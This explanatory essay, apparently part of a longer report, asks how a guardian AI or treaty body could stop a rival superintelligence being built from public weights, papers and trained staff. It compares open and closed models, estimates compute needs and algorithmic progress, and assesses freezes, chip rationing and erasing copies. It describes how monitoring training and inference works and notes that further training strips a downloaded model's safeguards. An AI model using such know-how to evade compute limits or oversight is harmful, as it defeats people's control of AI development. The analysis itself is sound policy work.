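# Destroying or controlling existing AI weights, publications and trained experts

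## What does it mean to block rival superintelligences once AI know-how has spread?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists yet, though several companies say they want to build one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, where he used the word for any intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He left open how such an intellect would work or what it would run on. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less capable system that matches humans across cognitive work without far exceeding them.

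Many people want nobody to build a superintelligence for now. In October 2025, a group that included Nobel laureates called for a ban on developing superintelligence until experts agree that it can be done safely (The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, 2025). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues trace the danger to how developers make these systems. Developers can't set an AI's goals directly or read them afterwards, and a mistake with a superintelligence might leave humanity no chance to correct it. They also worry about AGI, because it could do AI research itself and speed up the development of far stronger systems.

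There is also a reason to act before the first dangerous system exists. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) point out in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that an AGI might be expensive to develop but very cheap to copy, so it could spread quickly once somebody had made one.

A blocking mandate is an instruction to prevent anyone from creating a rival superintelligence. No rival exists yet, but whoever receives the mandate will start late, because much of what a rival's builders would need is already available. Capable AI models are stored on private computers around the world, the research behind them is published, and many people know how to do the work.

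### Who would hold the mandate

One candidate for blocking rivals is a guardian AI, a superintelligence with the limited task of preventing catastrophes, including the creation of a rival. The idea's most familiar name, "AI Nanny", comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed a machine that would watch over humanity for a while and then go away, as a nanny does when the children have grown up. In his journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), the nanny has "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers" and either delays the Singularity or forestalls it for good. The Singularity, in this literature, is a runaway process in which AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence.

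"Mildly" shouldn't be taken too literally, because Goertzel's 2011 essay suggests a nanny perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, which Bostrom would surely have counted as a superintelligence. It would draw on online and physical surveillance systems worldwide, control a massive force of robots, and be linked to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation. Goertzel would build in strong inhibitions against rewriting its own goals or quickly raising its intelligence. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and within 200 years (a number he admits is arbitrary) hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

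One item on Goertzel's list requires the nanny to stop anyone from developing a technology that could keep it from pursuing its other goals. This plainly covers a second superintelligence, and arguably also a good method of hiding from the nanny's surveillance. It applies to technologies that somebody might develop and includes no instruction about papers or programs that already exist. Goertzel also wants the nanny to have a strong inhibition against any action that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. Erasing files from every home computer might well be such an action, and the list does not rank the two items.

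One premise of Goertzel's argument is that as technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. If he is right, a paper or program already in circulation that is harmless in the hands of a small group today may not stay harmless, even if nobody adds to it.

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagined a much narrower guardian, a "gatekeeper" superintelligence whose only goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. It is one of twelve possible futures from the book that Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. The gatekeeper isn't meant to cure diseases or end poverty, which make up much of the nanny's list. It tolerates a great deal of existing AI, since helper robots of slightly less than human intelligence and human-machine cyborgs are everywhere in this world. Yet even this minimal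 interference leaves technological progress "forever stymied".

What counts as "as little as necessary" depends on how far AI knowledge has spread when the gatekeeper starts. If nobody had published anything about AI, the gatekeeper could perhaps watch a handful of laboratories and leave everyone else alone. Once the methods have spread, it has more places to watch and may also have things to take back.

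It is unclear whether anyone could build a safe guardian, or "nanny". According to *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that this would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence that reliably keeps goals humans can live with. Goertzel's essay answers a related objection, that a nanny would be *harder* to build than a Friendly AI that improves itself. He finds this wholly implausible, because the hard part is keeping goals stable through radical self-modification, and a nanny hardly modifies itself. That seems a fair reply to that objection, but it is a weaker reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, whose argument requires only that the two problems overlap heavily. If they do, a nanny would arrive little sooner than the safe superintelligence it was supposed to give people time to build.

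People could do some or all of the guarding instead. Alexey Turchin worries that Goertzel's nanny would be too hard to control, so his *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes either a working model of a human mind or a group of people who use narrow AI, which handles a limited range of tasks, to monitor the world. A treaty body could hold the same mandate without superhuman help, and Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would create one, with the United States and China in the lead. In "1984", a grimmer scenario on Tegmark's list, a human-led surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research.

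If a guardian AI exists, somebody has already built a superintelligence, so a complete recipe for one exists in the guardian's own workings and in the heads of the people who made it. A treaty body that acts before anyone builds one would face a large amount of relevant know-how, but no proof that it is enough to build a superintelligence.

### What a model is, and what it takes to make one

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers it learns in training. Scher and colleagues put the count at hundreds of billions to trillions for current systems. Engineers do not write these numbers themselves. An automated process feeds the model large amounts of data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the outputs improve. The weights and a short program are enough to run the model, and a copy of the weights file works as well as the original. Running the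 model is called inference. The computer combines a user's question with the weights to produce an answer, which leaves the weights unchanged.

Post-training is further training of a model that has already gone through its main training, for instance to make it better at programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from this later stage. The report also counts as post-training methods that let a model use more computing power while it produces an answer, although these strictly belong to inference. Someone who holds a downloaded model can use either approach to make it more capable long after its developer has stopped working on it.

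All of this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. The total used to train a model is its training compute. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need nearly 160 years to train gpt-oss-120B, while five thousand such chips running nonstop would need less than two weeks. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so a person may be able to run a model that they could never have trained.

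The gap explains why proposals to control AI focus so much on chips. Frontier development needs thousands of them, and they are expensive and specialised. But a limit on computing power weakens over time, because know-how can partly substitute for chips. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues note that the capability of models trained at a fixed scale rises rapidly for this reason, and because the data improve.

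The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send in their questions, so the developer can change the model or switch it off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, and they spread power more widely and make safety research possible. The document also warns that people can tamper with an open-weight model after its release, so risk assessments have to consider what the model could do after hostile post-training.

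Models can also be open to different degrees. *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, from the OECD's AI policy site, divides a model into code, documentation and data, and counts both the weights and the training datasets as data. A developer can release some of these parts and withhold others. Someone with only the weights can run and post-train the model, but may not know how to train a similar one from scratch.

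### Three stocks and four policies

Whoever held the mandate to block rival superintelligences would face three stocks of existing know-how: released weights, publications and code, and trained people. New models, new papers and newly trained engineers are the flows that add to these stocks.

The holder has four possible policies towards each stock. It can leave the stock alone. A freeze stops additions but leaves the existing stock in place. Denial of use also leaves the stock in place but withholds something people need to use it, such as large amounts of computing power. Rollback reduces the stock itself by destroying weights, withdrawing publications or removing people's ability to use their skills.

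Suppose that an engineer downloaded gpt-oss-120B in 2025 and keeps the file on a drive at home.

If the authorities leave such models alone, a user with a copy can run it, post-train it, share it with her friends and replace it next year with something better. Under a freeze, the better model never comes out, but her copy still works and she can still post-train it on whatever machine she has. The freeze forbids her from putting the improved version online, because that would add to the stock of available models, but a ban on new releases doesn't cover a version she keeps to herself.

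Under denial of use, she also keeps the drive, but the authorities ration computer chips. This policy can be more or less strict. She might still be able to ask the model questions but not rent the thousands of chips needed to train it into something much stronger. A tighter ration would stop her from running it at all.

To carry out a rollback, an enforcer has to find out that the engineer's drive exists, get hold of it and erase the file, then do the same for every other copy of the model. An enforcer can uphold a freeze on releases by watching developers and the sites where people publish models, and can deny use by tracking chips, without needing to know what is on the drive.

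The same policies look like this when applied to all of the stocks:

| Stock | Freeze | Denial of use | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Developers release no new models | Copies remain, but holders cannot get enough computing power | Enforcers find and erase the copies |
| Publications and code | Researchers publish nothing new on the restricted subjects | Anyone may read the old papers, but nobody can test the methods at scale | Archives, libraries and private holders give up the material |
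| Trained people | Universities and companies train no new specialists | Specialists keep their skills but have no large computers to work on | Enforcers stop specialists from using their skills |

Denial of use and rollback are harder to tell apart when applied to people. An engineer who cannot find a large computer and one whom the law bars from the field may both end up doing other work. But denial of use restricts machines, so the enforcer doesn't need to identify the engineer, whereas rollback restricts the engineer herself.

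A guardian or treaty body could apply different policies to different things. For example, it could freeze publications, deny large computers to anyone who holds weights and leave the specialists alone. Some combinations make little sense, such as erasing old models while developers keep releasing new ones, so rollback more or less presupposes a freeze. The most extreme option is "reversion", another of the scenarios that Conn lists, in which humanity returns to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. Tegmark thinks that only a global totalitarian state could enforce this, because any group that defected would gradually gain the wealth and power to take over. A blocking mandate requires much less, only that nobody builds a rival, and it doesn't specify the means. Can its holder achieve that with freezes and denial of use, or must it also take back what people already have, if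 anything could justify doing so?

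## Could a rival superintelligence be built from what is already public?

Judging by the evidence up to autumn 2026, public material is probably not enough to build a rival superintelligence without a very large number of chips. Nobody can prove this, because nobody knows how to build a superintelligence. But a builder starting from public material has only a few options: improving an open-weight model, training a larger model with published methods, or using existing models as AI researchers. The last is the most worrying, because it could produce methods that make a lack of chips matter less.

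### How far open models trail closed ones

Anyone who starts from public models starts some months behind the leading companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model has to score higher than the closed one, rather than close enough that the difference could be noise. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

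The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones, and that closed labs don't always release their best models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6. On the simulated network, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have gained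 ground in hacking. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, thinks GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyber when it came out, though significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, made a similar comparison with a different general index, from the company Artificial Analysis. More recent results appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, including a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on 60 photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

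| What the test covers | Date | Lag of the open models |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter comparison) |
| General capabilities (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | July 2026 | just under 7 months for the best open model |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
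| Cyber capabilities (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AI research takes days or weeks of connected steps, so it resembles the simulated network more than the short tasks. The longer lags may therefore be the better guide, but this is only a guess. AISI treats the network result as its weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it warns against drawing conclusions about anything beyond cyber.

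A short lag also shows only that open developers can catch up, which is easier than going first. They may catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Someone who wants to build the first superintelligence has no stronger model to copy, unless a guardian AI is already answering the public's questions.

### Improving an open-weight model

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough further training on enough data will undo any safeguard in a downloaded model. So a model's refusal to help with dangerous work will delay a determined builder only briefly. The weights, the software for further training and many of the methods are public. The builder still has to find the chips, good training data and people who know how to use them, and would lack whatever the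 leading companies have learned about post-training and kept secret.

Post-training can improve a model a lot with relatively little extra compute. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scores about 133 on the capabilities index and the May 2025 version of R1 scores about 142, a gain slightly larger than the gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Estimated training compute rose by about a fifth, from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model in the same family, reached 146 with an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

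The step from V3 to R1 still took an extra 7 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times the limit on post-training in the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues. That agreement would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. At half their rated speed, those chips would need almost three years to repeat the step from V3 to R1, and about five months to use up the permitted 10²³ FLOP. Better methods would shorten these times. With current methods, a small group could noticeably improve a downloaded model, but far more slowly than a company could.

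It could also improve the tools around the model without changing the weights. These tools are the software that lets the model run programs, read files and try again after a mistake. According to Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI, the usual comparisons test coding with a basic command line and a fixed limit on text, although developers train their models to work inside much richer coding software. AISI likewise thinks that its set-up slightly understates what open models can do. So the public models are probably somewhat more capable than their scores suggest, though it's unclear by how much.

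None of this has put an open model ahead of the best closed models in these comparisons. The companies behind open models post-train them professionally, with far more than 16 chips, yet Interconnects AI puts their lag on Epoch's index at roughly three to seven months since R1 came out. A rival's builders would have to do much better than these companies, starting from the same files.

### Training a larger model with published methods

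A richer builder could train a new model instead of using downloaded ones. Developers such as DeepSeek have published detailed accounts of how they train their models, and the results suggest that a newcomer with good methods can train a capable model. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and scores 126. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, used little more than a quarter of that compute and scores 148.

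Training closed frontier models has taken much more compute. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, and labels both figures speculative. To match the GPT-5 figure in a hundred days, a builder would need over 15,000 H100s running at half speed, or roughly $480 million of chips at the price above. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on work with his colleagues, compares one H100's power consumption to an average home's. By that comparison, the builder would use about as much electricity as a town, which would be hard to hide.

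Someone with only the weights of open-weight models would also have to collect and clean their own training data. Casper and colleagues describe training sets of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and note that developers may discover bad choices of data only at the end of a long training run, when they may have to start again. The need for data is also growing. Epoch AI found in 2025 that training data per active parameter (roughly, per weight that the model uses at one time) had been growing about threefold a year in open-weight models.

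A builder might also hire technical staff from the top AI companies, who would bring at least part of what those companies haven't published. Scher estimates that these companies employ one or two thousand technical staff in total.

A builder who had all of this might still not end up with a superintelligence. Companies have already trained models at the scale of GPT-5, and none of those models is superintelligent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training compute would produce especially dangerous capabilities. They propose a low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on new training because of this uncertainty, and because setting the limit too high would do so much harm.

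Another worry is that approaches other than deep learning, the method behind today's large models, might need far fewer chips. The key idea for one that works could already be in an old paper. Tests of today's models can't rule this out, so some risk from the public literature will remain however badly the open models perform.

### Putting existing models to work as AI researchers

If models could do AI research, a builder could use copies of one to replace some of the missing staff and rediscover methods that the leading companies keep secret. The copies would propose and test changes to the training process, and the builder would use the best ones to train a better model for the next round. The open-weight models and the research literature are public, but the builder would still need chips for the experiments, and the open models probably aren't good enough at research yet.

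Running the models is cheap. AISI estimates that an attempt on its simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens of text, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Experiments are more of a problem, because a small test doesn't always show whether a method will work in a large model. Someone without many chips could use a downloaded model to generate research ideas but might never find out which ones work.

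The leading companies report fast progress in using their own closed models for research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had developed an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene.

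Anthropic published a different measure the same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It reported that the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. It is reasonable to doubt the exact figure, because Claude does this work under human supervision and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The rise is harder to dismiss, unless the ratings also became more generous over those six months.

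An independent study, Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), had less favorable results. It gave research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the findings fit OpenAI's description of its intern, which works on well-defined tasks while people decide what is worth doing.

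There is little direct evidence of how well open models do AI research, and the other tests provide only indirect evidence. CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks. If the same order holds for research, GLM-5.2, the best open model of June 2026, was a weaker researcher than Opus 4.8, whose work the NeurIPS authors turned down.

### The case for halting before dangerous systems exist

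Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. As long as no existing model is dangerous to run, a treaty body can concentrate on training and let people keep using the models they have. Once someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or one that can automate a substantial part of AI development, the treaty body has to control inference as well as training. A model that automates AI development could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for restrictions on hardware.

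Inference is much harder to control than training. In large training runs, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. Scher suggests that inspectors could limit the bandwidth between the groups, which would make large training runs very inefficient. The same limit would barely affect inference, where the groups exchange little data. To catch a forbidden use of inference, inspectors would need to know which model somebody is running and what they are using it for.

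The plan for enforcing a ban on research has a similar weakness. Inspectors can interview a few thousand researchers and check where they work, but this helps only while humans do most of the research. Once AIs do most of it, the treaty body has to find out whether anyone is using them to develop AI, which Scher calls "a much harder problem".

Dangerous models could also end up on home computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year. If the same is true of research ability, a treaty body would have about a year between the first closed model that can do dangerous research and the first one that runs on a gaming computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and don't think anyone should.

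Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, so a treaty body that planned to wait and stop at the last moment might not know when that moment had come. In his talk, Scher compares waiting to driving towards a cliff edge in fog.

How much the problem changes depends on how many copies of a model progress requires. If useful research needs thousands of copies running for months, plus large experiments, then it needs a data centre. A treaty body that already tracks large clusters of chips would have a good chance of finding it, and could leave gaming computers alone. MIRI's argument is much stronger if a few copies on a few chips are enough, and these models would be looking for exactly the methods that reduce the compute they need.

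### Has anyone trained a dangerous model since?

In August 2025 Scher said nobody had trained a dangerous model "to my knowledge", so he thought a treaty could ban large training runs and still allow inference. He was speaking for himself, since his colleagues hadn't reviewed the slides. But the agreement they published together that November rests on the same judgement, because it focuses on preventing training.

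For closed models, the judgement now looks doubtful. If Anthropic's number is roughly right, its models were leading a quarter of its research and development a year after the talk, which is at least close to automating a substantial part of AI development. The rejected papers are a reason to think that models can't yet run the whole process alone. But MIRI's argument requires only that models speed up the search for better algorithms enough to offset a limit on chips, and nobody outside the companies can check whether they do.

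A treaty body that started work today should therefore monitor what the leading companies run as well as what they train. This seems manageable for now, because inspectors would deal with only a few firms, and each firm still controls its own model.

Scher's judgement probably still holds for open models, but perhaps by only a few months. According to Epoch AI, in October 2026 GLM-5.3, the top open model on the cyber version of its index, scored as high as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If open models trail closed ones in research ability by four to seven months, they would reach the level of the closed models of August 2026 between December 2026 and March 2027.

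This is a crude calculation. Anthropic's 26% depends not only on Claude but also on the company's staff, chips and internal software, which nobody can download. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. The lag could grow, or a freeze on new releases could stop open models from catching up.

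Open models can be dangerous without helping anyone build a superintelligence. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A guardian AI tasked with preventing catastrophes in general might care a great deal about this, but it doesn't show that public models would help anyone build a rival.

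### What would show that the public stock has become dangerous

The danger is that public material might let a builder do without the things a treaty body can withhold, above all chips. Higher benchmark scores wouldn't settle whether it can. A fairly direct test would be to give a team some open-weight models, the published papers and code, and no more chips than a treaty would leave unmonitored, such as the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft. The team would have the models search for a way to reach a fixed capability with less training compute. Outside researchers would then repeat the training to check that the method really uses less compute, and try it in larger models.

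One small saving in computing power would prove little, because human researchers find those all the time. It would be alarming if the models found savings faster than a good human team with the same chips, and if the improved model from each round did better research in the next. Each round would reduce the number of chips a builder needs, so rationing chips would become less effective. Freezing new releases wouldn't help, because the builder would already have everything required.

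It would also be bad news if somebody post-trained a downloaded model within the 10²³ FLOP limit and overtook the best closed models instead of trailing them by months, or if a newcomer used published methods to match the frontier with a small fraction of the usual training compute.

If a model failed the test, that would be only mildly reassuring, because tools and post-training methods improve and the same weights that fail in 2026 might pass in 2027. Regular retests would help detect this, but a pass would come too late to contain that model because people would already have copies.

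It therefore makes sense to test closed models first, while their developers can still switch them off. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months, the treaty body would have about half a year after a closed model passed to stop anyone from releasing the weights of a model that could also pass.

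## Why is an existing stock harder to control than new additions?

A treaty body has to succeed only once, in a place it already knows about, to stop a company from releasing a model. If it tries to undo the release a month later, it has to find and remove every copy of the file.

A developer that wants to add a strong open-weight model to the public stock needs thousands of chips, weeks or months of training and a website to publish the file on. Inspectors who miss the purchase of the chips may still notice the training run, and if they miss that too, they can put pressure on the website. The developer also has offices, a bank account and managers whom the threat of prison could deter.

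Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep the file for decades without buying anything, publishing anything or even opening it. Enforcers usually catch people through what they do, and keeping a file requires no action. Developers publish weights so that strangers can find them, but a private copy works just as well if nobody else knows about it.

New papers can come from many more sources than new large models. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, and any of them could post a new method online in an afternoon. A freeze on papers would therefore be harder to uphold than a freeze on large models. The enforcer would still have some advantage, because the author has to do something new and other people have to notice it before it helps them.

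Each failure to enforce a freeze has lasting effects. Suppose ten developers each try to release one forbidden model a year, and the treaty body stops each attempt with probability 0.999. Over ten years, it has about a 90% chance of stopping all hundred attempts. If it misses one, that model joins the existing stock, which is much harder to control than new releases.

### The last copy

Suppose 10,000 people each hold a copy of a dangerous model, and an enforcer has a 99.9% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. Even at that rate, which would be remarkable for a police force, the enforcer would miss an average of 10 copies (10,000 × 0.001). The chance of finding every copy would be 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

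To have even odds of getting every copy, the enforcer would need to find each holder with probability 0.99993. For a 99% chance, its probability of missing each holder could be only about one in a million. With its original 99.9% success rate, the same enforcer would have a 99% chance of finding every one of ten companies.

A second search would probably work less well than the first. If it also found each remaining holder with probability 0.999, it would very likely catch the last ten, but those ten probably escaped the first search for a reason. Perhaps they hid the drive well, or live in a country that turned the inspectors away, and the same thing would protect them again. They can also make more copies between the searches. If each of the ten passes the file to a thousand people, there will be about as many holders as before the first search.

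The enforcer is even less likely to get every copy if some holders are harder to catch than others, which seems closer to how people would behave. Imagine that 9,980 of the holders hand over the file as soon as the law requires it, while the other 20 hide it and each have a 50% chance of getting away with it. The average chance of finding a holder is still 99.9%, and ten copies still survive on average, but the chance that the enforcer gets every copy falls to about one in a million.

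Assuming independence could also be too pessimistic. A guardian AI might have a single tool that either reads every computer in the world or fails completely. If the tool works with probability 0.999, the whole rollback does too. A guardian that powerful may be able to erase files in a way that no human institution could, although it would still have to deal with disconnected drives.

Destroying 99.9% of most kinds of contraband would nearly solve the problem. A file is different because one surviving copy works as well as all the deleted ones and can be used to replace them. An enforcer that relies on denial of use has an easier task, since it can tolerate ten surviving copies as long as none of the holders can get enough chips to do anything dangerous with them.

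### Stocks that wear out

For some goods, a ban on new production also shrinks the existing stock over time, because the goods decay. Most modern nuclear weapons use tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every 12 years, so a country that stopped making it would see its supply shrink even if nobody confiscated any. But plutonium-239, the main ingredient of many warheads, takes about 24,000 years to decay by half, so a ban on new production would leave today's stock almost unchanged for any period a treaty could cover.

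Like plutonium, computer files can last a long time. A hard drive may fail after some years, but before then its owner can copy the files to a new one in minutes, at almost no cost and without losing any data.

Model files lose value and get deleted when better models come out, which is why few people still use the open models of 2023. If a freeze kept better models from coming out, today's would remain the best available and their owners would have more reason to keep them. Skills may fade without practice, so trained people are perhaps the only AI stock that a freeze would gradually reduce.

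### What a freeze achieves

A freeze helps mainly by keeping the existing stock from becoming more useful, even if it leaves every file and paper where it is.

Let C be the amount of compute that a builder would need to train a dangerous system with today's published methods. Suppose that research continues and divides this amount by r every year. After t years, the builder needs

C / rᵗ

If research stops, the builder still needs C, even though every old paper remains online. Someone who starts in ten years will need to get as many chips as someone who starts today.

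Nobody knows what C is. Take 10²⁷ FLOP purely as an illustration, which is twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4. The MIRI draft's limit on new training, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a thousand times lower. The time until a builder could make the dangerous system without exceeding the limit is

t = ln(1,000) / ln(r)

With r = 3, this comes to 6.3 years. After that, a builder could stay within the treaty's compute limit and still produce the system that the treaty was supposed to prevent. A treaty body could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a threefold yearly improvement means that a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

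### How fast does the need for compute fall?

The value of a freeze depends heavily on r, and researchers disagree about it by more than a factor of ten.

The usual figure, a threefold fall each year in the compute needed for a given level of performance, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others. Their central estimate is that this compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a yearly fall by a factor of about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Earlier estimates of the pace were similar or slower. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, lists a halving time of 16 months from a 2020 study and a rather uncertain 9 months from a 2022 one.

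Two groups published higher estimates in December 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. It then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds by itself, since the models within a family share the same methods and data but differ in size. It treated the rest of the improvement in frontier models as algorithmic progress. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year.

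The range around that estimate runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×, mostly because the Llama model families give different rates. The two older families imply 4× or 5×, and the newest implies about 20×, for reasons the researchers could not identify. When they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. They also warn that methods may improve faster for very large training runs than for small ones, but they did not have enough data to check.

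The other estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is higher still and uses a simpler method. For each level of capability on a general index, the paper takes the smallest amount of compute anyone had used to reach that level and measures how fast this record fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across the levels was 16× per year, and a weighted average was about 60×. The author doesn't fully trust either number. His overall estimate for the following year was about 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

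Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the results because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods. The author removed both and still got a median of 16× and an average of 44×, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objection holds up better. The rates for individual capability levels range from about 2× to about 30,000× a year, so the method can't be very reliable. Still, Shah agreed that 3× is too low for what the post was measuring, and he predicted a fall of roughly 13-fold over the year to September 2026.

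The post measures how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. As with the open models' lag, this is catching up, which is easier than going first.

The lower rates therefore seem more relevant to a treaty body that acts before anyone has built a superintelligence. A guardian AI's rivals would be catching up with the guardian, so the compute they need might fall at roughly the higher rates. A guardian would then have more reason than a treaty body to want an early freeze.

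Some people doubt that there is a steady trend. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that much of the measured progress comes from a couple of one-off changes. The biggest was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the model. Suppose its compute savings over the old design are ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. The usual method would then record a tenfold improvement over those years even if nobody had invented anything new. Byrnes thinks other changes to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or around 30% a year.

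Byrnes wrote the post quickly and says he has no experience training language models, so his numbers are rough. But his argument, which he takes largely from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is worth taking seriously.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

The measured fall in the cost of reproducing GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, depends heavily on what one counts as progress. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who puts the original cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for a week. In January 2026 Karpathy beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with eight H100s in about three hours, for roughly $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

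Better algorithms explain only part of the fall in cost, because hardware also became cheaper. Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* describes the whole fall as an improvement in training efficiency. The $73 run used about 220 times fewer chip-hours than the original, but this is partly because an H100 does far more arithmetic per hour than a chip from 2019. Each chip-hour also cost $3 instead of $8.

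Byrnes offers a rough breakdown of the 600-fold fall: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8× from better training data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations required, together by a factor of 40, or about 1.7× a year. If he is right about the data, a freeze on papers alone would miss the largest source of progress, and an enforcer would also have to stop the release of better datasets. A later result from Karpathy's project supports him on this point. In March 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 2.8 hours to 2 hours by switching datasets.

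The table applies each rate to the illustrative 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column shows when the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could finish the job in a year at half their rated speed.

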